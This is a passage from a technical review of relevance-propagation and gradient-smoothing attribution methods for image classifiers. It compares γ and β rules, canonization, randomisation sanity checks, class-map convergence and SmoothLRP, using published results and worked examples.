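per unit of relevance. With γ = 10, the condition allows the negative contributions to be up to 3.2 times as large as the positive ones, and the positive group gets less than 1.40. With γ = 100, the ratio can reach 10, and with γ = 1000 it can reach 31.6, where the positive group gets less than 1.03. So the required γ depends on the activations and weights of the particular network. No fixed value is safe for every possible neuron, since a ratio of exactly $1 + \gamma$ always gives a zero denominator. Binder and colleagues did not check how often their condition held in the experiments of the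 2025 preprint.

In the supplement to the 2026 conference version, Binder and colleagues tested the settings with masking. They computed MoRF curves on ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and averaged them over 1,000 ImageNet images. The curves became worse when γ was too low or β was too high. For SwinV2-Tiny, they illustrated the problem with a picture of a tricycle, comparing γ = 10, which is too low, with γ = 1000, which is appropriate.

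γ = 10 was too low in this network, which suggests that neurons with negative sums matter there. If every neuron that carried relevance had a positive sum, then under the ReLU limit γ = 10 would allow the absolute scores to grow by no more than a factor of 1.2 per layer, and raising γ to 1000 would change very little. The masking evidence is also limited because it covers only the MoRF order. On ViT-B-16, a method could look good in that order and still do badly once the researchers included LeRF.

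### A γ that tunes itself

Binder and colleagues also introduce lifted-γ, an automatically tuned version of the rule for which the user still supplies a nominal value. In the tricycle example, they set this value to 10, which was too low for the ordinary rule.

They compared how stable the two versions were under random noise. For each image, they made two sets of noisy copies, averaged the maps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. They did the same for the gradient and divided its median distance by LRP's, so a ratio above 1 means that LRP was more stable. The table shows the results for 100 copies per set, after rescaling the averaged maps to the same overall size.

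| Network | γ = 100 | γ = 1000 | Lifted-γ = 100 | Lifted-γ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SwinV2-Tiny | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Lifted-γ was more stable than the ordinary rule on all three networks, with by far the largest improvement on SwinV2-Tiny. The nominal value of γ made no visible difference on ResNet-50 or SwinV2-Tiny, as one would want from automatic tuning. It still mattered on EfficientNetV2-S, where even the better setting only matched the gradient.

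The ordinary rule was less stable than the gradient in five of the six cases. Even γ = 1000, which gave an appropriate map of the tricycle, had a ratio of only 0.1 on SwinV2-Tiny. A low ratio therefore does not rule out a good individual map. A map that hardly changes under noise could also be consistently wrong, so these ratios cannot show that lifted-γ gives more faithful explanations.

On ResNet-50, lifted-γ may do little more than count only positive contributions, as LRP-β does with β = 0. Both have a ratio of 1.2, and without the rescaling their ratios are nearly identical, at 462.8 for lifted-γ (with a nominal γ of 1000) and 462.7 for LRP-β. On SwinV2-Tiny, the unscaled ratios differ, at 22,806 for lifted-γ and 12,004 for LRP-β.

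The results for EfficientNetV2-S need particular caution. Before rescaling, the 2026 supplement gives a ratio of 0.1 for ordinary LRP-γ with γ = 100 and 100 noisy copies. The 2025 preprint gives 2,088.6 for a comparison with the same description. This difference of more than 10,000-fold suggests that the result depends heavily on some detail of the implementation or set-up. The ResNet-50 figures changed much less, from 358.5 to 255.1.

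### Rules based on magnitude

Another way to keep the denominator away from zero is to sum the absolute values of the contributions. The absLRP rule, from 2024, takes this approach. For a neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.9, the absolute values add up to 9.9 rather than 0.1, because opposite signs no longer cancel.

A rule of this kind can either keep or drop the signs in the numerator. If it keeps them, the neuron's inputs get 0.505 and −0.495 per unit of relevance. These add up to only 0.01, so the rule loses 99% of the relevance at this neuron. If it drops them, the inputs get 0.505 and 0.495, which add up to 1, but the input that lowered the neuron's activation now appears to have raised it. LRP-γ and LRP-β conserve the total and keep the signs, but only by distorting the relative size of the positive and negative contributions.

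### The same γ in different papers

Published values of γ vary widely. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann, 2026) used γ = 0.25 for the LRP maps of VGG-16, and Achtibat and colleagues chose the same value for the convolutional layer of their vision transformer. The appropriate value in the tricycle example is 4,000 times as high.

Differences between the networks are part of the explanation. VGG-16 applies a ReLU after every convolution, so even a small γ limits the growth of the scores there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Achtibat and colleagues got their large improvement with γ = 0.05 in the linear layers of a transformer, where sums can be negative.

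The formulas also differ in that the TU Berlin formula boosts positive weights, while Binder and colleagues boost positive contributions. These are equivalent when no activation is negative, but a transformer's linear layers often receive negative inputs. Take a neuron with activations of 1 and −1 and weights of 3 and 2, so that its contributions are 3 and −2. LRP-0 gives scores of 3 and −2 per unit of relevance. With γ = 1, boosting the positive contribution changes these scores to 1.5 and −0.5. Boosting the weights leaves them unchanged, because both weights are positive and both contributions double.

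Programs might also treat negative sums differently. A program that boosted the negative contributions whenever the sum was negative would keep the denominator away from zero at any positive γ, so it could use much smaller values of γ. The choice of layers also matters, since a value that works in a composite may fail when the γ-rule applies to the whole network. A published γ is therefore useful only together with the network, the formula and the list of layers it applies to. It will probably need tuning again for a different network or program.

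### Merging batch normalisation first

The result of LRP can also depend on how the network is written. The main example is batch normalisation. Its scale and shift are constants after training, so the user can merge them into the weights and bias of the neighbouring linear or convolutional layer without changing the network's function. Pahde (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, calls this step canonization.

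If a neuron computes $\sum_j a_j w_j + b$ and batch normalisation multiplies the result by $s$ and adds $t$, the merged neuron has

$$w_j' = s\,w_j, \qquad b' = s\,b + t.$$

LRP-0 gives the inputs the same scores either way, as long as it counts the shift as a bias. The other rules generally do not, because they treat positive and negative contributions differently and a negative scale swaps the two. For example, suppose a neuron without a bias has contributions of 3 and −2, and batch normalisation then multiplies their sum by −1 and adds 2, giving an output of 1. Because of the negative scale, the input that contributed −2 raises this output. The table shows the scores per unit of relevance with γ = 1.

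| Version of the network | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2 | Constant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate batch normalisation | −0.50 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| Merged | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two versions of the network compute the same output, but the second input's score is almost five times as high in the merged version. In the separate version, LRP-γ reduces that input's share because its contribution is still negative at that point. After merging, LRP-γ uses the sign that the contribution has in the final output. Merging therefore makes the explanation depend less on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the network into layers.

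Merging does not automatically make the map more faithful. According to Pahde, earlier work arguably found better explanations after merging, but for simple architectures such as VGG and ResNet. The benefit is hard to measure because researchers have only a vague idea of what makes an explanation good, and their proposed metrics partly contradict one another. This also makes it hard to choose γ, β and the composite scheme. In response, Pahde combines an evaluation framework with a systematic search over the settings. Such a search can replace guesswork, but the quality of the settings it finds is limited by the metric it optimises.

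## Whether suppressing noise also discards information

LRP-γ and LRP-β make maps smoother by limiting the effect of negative contributions, but these contributions help distinguish classes. With LRP-β at β = 0, which ignores negative contributions, the maps for different classes can become nearly identical. Such a map may show which image features the network detected, but it can't be used to explain why the network predicted one class over another.

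### Clean, stable and faithful maps

A map is clean if its scores form a pattern a person can recognise. A clean map is not necessarily stable or faithful, but people can easily mistake it for a faithful one.

An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, makes clean maps without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found its output strikingly similar to some attribution maps for Inception v3. They also tested guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, on a network trained to estimate age from bone X-rays. The map it made after they gave the network completely random weights was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the trained network. A clean map that barely changes when the weights are randomized cannot explain the trained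 network's estimate.

The reverse also happens, as in the earlier linear model with alternating weights, whose scattered map is both stable and correct.

Zhang and Zhu (2019) provide a more realistic case in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their SmoothGrad maps were noisy for ordinary networks but followed the outlines of objects for adversarially trained ones. Zhang and Zhu then altered the textures in the test images while keeping the shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network recognised only 7% of the images it had previously classified correctly, compared with 15% to 21% for the adversarially trained networks. A deliberately undertrained ordinary network also managed only 7%, so lower accuracy on normal images does not explain the difference. The ordinary network evidently depended more on texture, so a map with clean outlines would misrepresent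 how it classified images.

### How maps for different classes converge

The strongest objection to positive-only rules comes from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf in *When Explanations Lie*. It uses the matrix form of LRP, in which each neuron's shares form a column that sums to 1. With β = 0, no entry is negative. Take a layer with two neurons above and two below:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

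Suppose class A's relevance starts entirely in the first neuron and class B's in the second, and every layer has this matrix.

| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Difference in first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.0024 |

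The difference between the two maps starts as (1, −1), and multiplying this by $M$ gives (0.3, −0.3). Each layer therefore shrinks the difference to 0.3 times its previous size, so after five layers it is $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$ times its original size. Both maps approach (4/7, 3/7), which $M$ leaves unchanged.

Real networks have a different matrix in every layer, but the mechanism is similar. Each column of the product is a weighted average of the columns of the matrix below, and repeated averaging brings the columns closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices in the sequence converge to a limit. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector, so every starting relevance gives the same pattern. The final layer, which decides between the classes, can then change only the map's scale or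 sign.

The theorem excludes limits with a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Two columns are orthogonal if, for example, two neurons have no positive inputs in common. This exclusion matters for convolutional networks, where a 1 × 1 filter connects only neurons at the same position in the image, so the maps converge separately at each position. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters mix positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers do. In a simulation, non-negative random matrices of roughly the same sizes as those in VGG-16 converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven steps.

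The common pattern still depends on the image, because the shares depend on the activations. A converged map can therefore highlight the object and score well on a masking test while containing almost no information about the class.

### Testing with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. In their main test, they randomised the weights from the top layer downwards, in 17 stages for Inception v3, and compared each new map with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

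Gradient maps changed substantially in these tests, while guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same under weight randomisation, whatever the layer or network. Gradient × input was harder to judge because the measures disagreed. The bird in one example remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of absolute scores stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Multiplying by the input preserves the picture's structure even when the gradient has changed completely, so a test that ignores signs can miss a large change in the explanation.

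The 2018 paper provides little evidence about LRP itself, since it tested LRP-ε only on MNIST, in an appendix. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP much more thoroughly, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images for each.

Their first experiment compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the rules that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In one example with VGG-16 and β = 0, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. After both maps were rescaled to between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference, normally the sum of absolute differences, was 0.000371.

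The second experiment repeated the weight randomisation on VGG-16. The converging rules again gave values close to 1, even after several convolutional layers had random weights. With β = 0, the map sometimes changed sign, so the researchers also compared the inverted map and used the higher of the two values.

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the weights unchanged and replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers. They propagated two of these random vectors to the input and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors have the same direction. Five vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. All the modified rules except DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on some network, and LRP-0 did not converge. With β = 0, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. This experiment provides the most direct evidence for the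 objection because it measures how much of the upper layers' relevance pattern reaches the input.

### Resemblance to the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another reason why some maps survive randomisation. In a hidden layer whose weight vectors point equally in all directions, the active neurons are those whose vectors point to the same side as the input. The ordinary gradient multiplies these vectors by output weights of either sign, so they largely cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the vectors with negative output weights. When the rest are summed, their components perpendicular to the input cancel and those along it add up, so the map resembles the input even though the network has learned nothing.

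Zheng, Sang and Xu prove this for networks with one hidden layer, random weights and many neurons, and they extend the argument to LRP-β with β = 0. They conclude that such maps show which input information the network uses, and that readers should not treat the values as scores for the features. Their explanation is compatible with the rank-one argument, which implies that the maps for different classes converge but does not determine what the common map looks like.

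### Problems with the randomisation test

A method can pass the weight randomisation test just by being noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this with the part of SSIM that compares the patterns in two patches:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, identical patches score 1, patches with a correlation of 0.5 score 0.50, and unrelated patches score 0.005. Because lower similarity counts as a better result on this test, a program that ignored the network and printed new random numbers each time would do extremely well. This is consistent with the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the average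 SSIM between gradient maps and random noise was 0.0003.

The gradient's good result may therefore be partly due to its noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that randomising the weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds gradient noise. The map would then change even more, for a reason unrelated to how well it explained the original network.

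A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. Binder, Weber and their co-workers kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. They used LRP-γ in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. Grass, skin and the surface of a lake remained largely irrelevant throughout, and the outline of a fish was still visible.

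Skip connections make the test harder to interpret because they carry signals past the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the new logits clearly correlated with the old ones, and randomising one late convolution hardly changed the map. A map that stays similar is not a fault if the network's outputs have not changed much. The researchers also argue that neurons with large activations are likely to contribute strongly even when the weights above them are random.

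The weight randomisation test also ranked methods differently from masking. When Binder, Weber and colleagues replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

The choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, because their maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as a typical problem of modified backpropagation, with guided backpropagation as its example. That warning is reasonable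 for the original tests, but it does not apply to every task.

These replies are convincing against using weight randomisation to rank methods, but much less convincing as a defence of β = 0, because two of the experiments in *When Explanations Lie* do not change the network. Noise may exaggerate the gap between the converging rules and the others after a switch to a random class, but it can't explain why the maps with β = 0 are almost identical.

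### Does insensitivity to weight size explain the result?

In their 2025 preprint on value bounds, Binder and colleagues suggest a different reason for LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation. Their bounds on LRP-β scores do not depend on the size of the weights, so large random weights cannot make the scores explode, and the maps should change less. They compare this to gradient clipping, a training technique that caps the size of gradients. The argument holds only partly for LRP-γ, because the γ that the bound requires depends on the activations.

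This probably explains why the scores stay within a similar range, but it explains little about where they fall in the image. A map with all its relevance on the cat can satisfy the same limit as one with all its relevance on the dog. The SSIM comparisons also rescale or normalise the maps first, which removes much of the difference in the size of their scores.

The experiments with larger β support the same conclusion. Sixt and colleagues found weaker convergence on VGG-16 with β = 4 than with β = 0. The rank-one argument can explain this difference, since a higher β gives the negative entries more influence. The limits are free of weight norms for every β, so that property alone cannot explain it.

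### Which rules lose the difference between classes

The theorem applies directly to β = 0, and LRP-γ approaches the same behaviour as γ grows. For example, suppose two neurons in one layer represent classes A and B and share three inputs. The first input contributes 3 to both neurons. The second contributes 2 to A and −2 to B, and the third contributes −2 to A and 2 to B. The table gives the scores per unit of relevance.

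| Rule | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 0.67, −0.67 | 1, −0.67, 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 0.88, 0.59, −0.47 | 0.88, −0.47, 0.59 | 0.17 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.75, 0.50, −0.25 | 0.75, −0.25, 0.50 | 0.36 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 10 | 0.62, 0.42, −0.04 | 0.62, −0.04, 0.42 | 0.63 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | 1.2, 0.8, −1 | 1.2, −1, 0.8 | −0.05 |
| LRP-β, β = 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.69 |

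As γ grows, the maps for different classes become more alike because the shared input dominates. A small γ keeps more of the difference between them but also allows more cancellation. The main results in *When Explanations Lie* do not cover LRP-γ, so they don't show how quickly its maps converge in a real network.

The two maps in the table are very different with β = 1, but negative entries do not guarantee such a difference. For example, if one neuron has contributions of 5 and −1 and another has contributions of 5 and −4.9, LRP-β with β = 1 gives both neurons' inputs scores of 2 and −1, so the difference disappears in one step. In the experiments, β = 1 still converged. Even β = 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50. It converged less on VGG-16, and its maps there were noisier.

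DeepLIFT suggests that positive and negative relevance need to interact. Its rule for linear layers lets relevance change sign as it passes through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Composite schemes help only partly. *When Explanations Lie* reports tests with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-β in the convolutional ones, much like the combination behind the rooster map. On VGG-16, changing the weights did change the map, but mainly by making it stronger in some regions and weaker in others. The upper layers could shift relevance between parts of the image but could not select different details within a region. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the scheme did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

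This failure is easy to miss when each image contains one object, as in most of ImageNet. A map that finds the only object looks right for the correct class, and people rarely check the map for another class. The failure may also do little harm in some applications, such as Sixt and colleagues' example of brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local features can predict the disease and the image has little conflicting evidence. But if a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the user needs to know which animal supported which answer.

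### Asking why one answer beat another

Subtracting one class's map from another's can recover the difference between them. After five layers of the matrix $M$, the maps for A and B differ by (0.0024, −0.0024), which rescales to (1, −1) and correctly shows that the first feature favours A and the second favours B. Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2018, similarly rescales each map to the same total before subtracting. But the remaining difference keeps shrinking with depth, and rounding errors eventually exceed it. With more than two features, the differences between various pairs of classes can also converge on a common pattern. Sixt and colleagues therefore conclude that subtraction makes the map more sensitive to the class but does not fix the underlying problem.

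Another option is to start LRP from the difference between two logits, but this does not necessarily help when β = 0 in the layers below. Suppose the difference gives the two neurons relevance of 2 and −1. After five layers of $M$, the map is (0.575, 0.425), which is again close to (4/7, 3/7). Subtracting maps with equal totals removes the common pattern, but the relevance from a logit difference generally does not sum to zero, so the pattern remains.

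A contrastive target is more promising with a rule that keeps negative contributions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate mistakes by language models. They took the first wrong token in an answer and a better alternative, and explained the difference between the two logits:

$$\Delta\ell = h^\top (w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{better}}),$$

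where $h$ is the model's final internal representation and each $w$ contains the output weights for one token. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out before the backward pass begins.

The researchers collected 926 failures on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. They kept only the cases where the alternative token led to a correct answer and the logits differed by more than 1, which left about 200, or roughly a fifth. The maps gave useful clues about some of these mistakes but not all, so the success was limited even on selected cases. A contrastive target also still depends on the propagation rule to carry the difference down to the input.

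## Reducing noise by averaging over perturbed inputs

If the gradient fluctuates around a steady value, averaging the gradients of many slightly perturbed inputs should approximate that value. SmoothGrad does this for gradient maps and SmoothLRP does it for LRP maps. Neither changes the network or the propagation rule, so averaging can be combined with any of the rules above. But the averaged map describes how the network behaves in a region around the input rather than only at the input itself, and a stable average can require an impractical number of perturbed copies.

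### Averages over inputs, a path and weights

SmoothGrad makes $m$ copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla f\big(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\big), \qquad \varepsilon^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each pixel gets independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines the method more generally as the expected gradient over any distribution of inputs near $x$. The sample average estimates this expectation.

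Integrated Gradients averages over a path instead. The user picks a baseline $z$ that stands for the absence of features, often a black image, and follows the straight line from $z$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(z + \alpha(x - z)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In practice a sum over perhaps 50 points replaces the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(z)$, a property similar to conservation.

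With only one feature, that property fixes its score exactly and so removes the noise. With several features it fixes only their sum. Take a two-pixel version of the earlier sine function,

$$f(x, y) = x + y + 0.01\sin\big(1000(x - y)\big),$$

with both pixels equal to 1. Masking either pixel with zero lowers the output by about 1. Gradient × input gives the pixels 11 and −9. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives 11 and −9, because the two pixels stay equal all along the path and the sine term never leaves the point where it is steepest. SmoothGrad moves the pixels independently. With $\sigma = 0.003$ and a very large number of copies, its scores (after multiplying by the input) are 1.001 and 0.999. This may help explain why Mehrpanah and colleagues found Integrated Gradients maps as scattered as plain gradient maps.

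The choice of baseline also affects the map, because a pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, a black object can't show up. Goh and colleagues tried random noise as the baseline for DenseNet121, an image classifier. In a MoRF masking test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, switching from a black baseline to a single noise baseline lowered the area under the curve from 23.63 to 21.51 (lower is better). Averaging over 20 noise baselines made the maps clearly smoother but lowered the area only slightly further, to 21.43.

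*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) keeps the input fixed, multiplies every network weight by a random number with mean 1, and averages the maps from the resulting networks. In the first layer this resembles SmoothGrad, since a 1% increase in a weight changes the neuron's sum as much as a 1% increase in the pixel it multiplies. Perturbing the weights in later layers does not correspond to perturbing pixels in this way. FusionGrad, a combined version, perturbs both the weights and the input.

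Bykov and colleagues tested these methods with plain gradients on 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs. To measure faithfulness, they took random groups of 32 pixels and correlated each group's summed scores with the change in output when those pixels were turned black. They measured instability as the largest change in the map under small perturbations of the input.

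| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.370 | 0.015 |

FusionGrad reduced instability by 80% but improved faithfulness by only 8%. Averaging is bound to make a map more stable, so the gain in faithfulness is a better measure of how much the explanation improved.

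### A question about the neighbourhood

Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise gives, in the limit of many copies, the exact gradient of a different function:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the network's average output over noisy versions of the input. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats it as a convolution, the operation that also blurs an image. This convolution is over the space of possible inputs, so it does not mix the scores of neighbouring pixels the way blurring the finished map would.

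To see how this averaging affects an explanation, suppose a network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ for a pixel with value $x$ between 0 and 1. The table gives the average slope for a pixel above the 0.5 threshold and one below it.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Slope at $x = 0.7$ | Slope at $x = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

At $x = 0.3$ the detector is off, and darkening the pixel further would change nothing. SmoothGrad still gives it a slope of 0.16 at $\sigma = 0.2$, because some of the noisy copies cross the threshold. This is an error if the map is meant to show which pixels contributed to this output, but not if it is meant to show which pixels could easily have contributed, which the plain gradient misses. At $\sigma = 1$ the two slopes are so close that the map hardly depends on which image the user wanted to explain.

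*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original one faithfully. However, the sine example shows that the original gradient is a poor standard for a relevance map. It is more useful to compare the smoothed map with the effects of masking the original input.

Some users are more interested in the neighbourhood of an image than in the image itself. Images of tissue samples vary in colour, for example, and a pathologist may want to know which evidence remains relevant despite this variation. Binder and colleagues therefore also averaged maps over random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The averaged map describes the family of images that these changes produce.

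### Choosing the noise level

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little visible change beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They had no quantitative test and said they did not know why the method worked. They suggested that noise may affect different textures differently. In that case, the average could look cleaner partly because the noise had disabled the network's texture detectors, even if the original prediction relied on them.

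In experiments by Bykov and colleagues, noise at the level recommended for SmoothGrad considerably reduced classification accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad cancels small fluctuations but also picks up large gradients from noisy copies of the input near the decision boundary. For NoiseGrad, they set the noise so that accuracy falls by about 5% of its margin over chance.

Goh and colleagues tested a wide range of noise levels with SmoothTaylor, which is related to SmoothGrad but multiplies each copy's gradient by the difference between the original input and the copy. On a linear model these products would average to zero, so SmoothTaylor measures something different from SmoothGrad, but both methods depend on sampling enough different gradients near the input. These are the results for DenseNet121 with 100 copies, where scatter is total variation summed over several image scales.

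| Noise level $\sigma$ | Masking curve (lower is better) | Scatter (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 1.19 |

With very little noise, most copies stay in the same linear region as the original input. Those copies all have the same gradient, so averaging them removes no noise. With too much noise, the copies barely resemble the image. As the noise level rises from 0.5 to 1, the maps get smoother but do worse in the masking test, so the two measures disagree. They also disagreed for ResNet152.

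The size of a linear region differs from image to image, so Goh and colleagues also searched for the best $\sigma$ for each image. Choosing it for smoothness reduced scatter to 0.99 but gave a masking result of 22.14, worse than the result with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5. Choosing it by the masking test gave 19.55, but this figure overstates how well the method works because they used the same test to select the maps and to evaluate them. A user who increases the noise until the map looks clean will probably add too much.

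### The SmoothLRP algorithm

SmoothLRP replaces the gradient in SmoothGrad with an LRP map:

1. Choose a propagation rule, a noise level $\sigma$, a number of copies $m$ and the class to explain.
2. Add random noise to the input, independently for each pixel.
3. Run the network on the noisy copy and store its activations.
4. Propagate relevance back from the chosen class to the pixels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $m$ maps, then average them pixel by pixel.

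The class must stay the same throughout, even if the network classifies some of the copies differently. The average estimates the expected relevance,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(x + \varepsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} R_i\big(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\big).$$

If the propagation rule conserves relevance, the averaged scores sum to the average logit of the perturbed copies, apart from the bias. This average can differ from the logit of the original input.

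With LRP-0, each of these maps is the gradient × input of a noisy copy, so SmoothLRP multiplies each gradient by that copy's pixel values before averaging. SmoothGrad × input averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the original image. For the threshold detector at $x = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, SmoothGrad × input gives the pixel a relevance of 0.048 and SmoothLRP gives it 0.096, because the pixel is brighter in the copies that activate the detector.

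Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothLRP*, tested the algorithm on VGG16 with 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.05. This is 5% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 1% after the usual normalisation of ImageNet images, well below what Smilkov and colleagues recommend. On a picture of a castle, they compared LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and a composite scheme with and without smoothing, and described the improvements as minor. The smoothed maps had less noise below the castle and more connected areas of positive relevance around it, most visibly for LRP-0.

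They then compared the composite scheme with its smoothed version on 300 ImageNet images. Smoothing reduced background noise in almost all of them and moved the main focus of the map in some. Six people surveyed about which map explained the label better tended to prefer the ordinary LRP map when it showed many details and edges, which smoothing often removed.

This is very little evidence, and Raulf and colleagues themselves call the results preliminary. They ran no masking test, so they could not tell whether the background relevance they removed was wrong, or which map was right when the focus moved. Six people's preferences don't establish that a map is accurate.

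They also found a use for the variation that averaging discards. Relevance scores varied more between noisy copies of an image when the image was adversarial, meaning that small targeted changes had caused the network to misclassify it. A simple threshold on this variance caught 138 of 253 adversarial images. Repeatedly setting the 1,000 most variable pixels to white restored the correct label in 44 of those 138. The method corrected only 17% of the adversarial images overall, so it is a weak defence, but the results suggest that the spread of the scores is worth keeping along with their mean.

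*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that an attacker can alter an image to make its gradient or LRP map match a chosen pattern, and that averaging over noise makes this considerably harder. An attacker who knows about the averaging can still target the averaged map.

### How many copies an average needs

The error of an average over $m$ perturbed copies of an input falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. Binder and colleagues confirm this rate for both gradient and LRP maps. The constant of proportionality differs between the two because it depends on how widely the scores vary from copy to copy.

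In the two-pixel example, the first pixel's slope averages 1 across the perturbed copies, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Averaging over 50 copies leaves a standard error of 1.0, as large as the score itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies.

Binder and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the lowest and highest values that a score can take. If these are $z_l$ and $z_u$, then

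$$m = \frac{(z_u - z_l)^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

copies are enough to keep the error of the average within $t$ with probability $1 - \delta$. For LRP-β in a network with $n$ layers, with the backward pass starting from a relevance of 1, the range is

$$z_u - z_l = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0, \\ 2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \text{if } \beta > 0. \end{cases}$$

Unlike the range for the gradient, this does not depend on the weight norms, which is the main theoretical result of the paper.

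Now suppose a user wants an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Then $\ln(2/0.05) = 3.69$, and for β = 0 the formula gives

$$m = \frac{1 \times 3.69}{2 \times 0.01} \approx 185.$$

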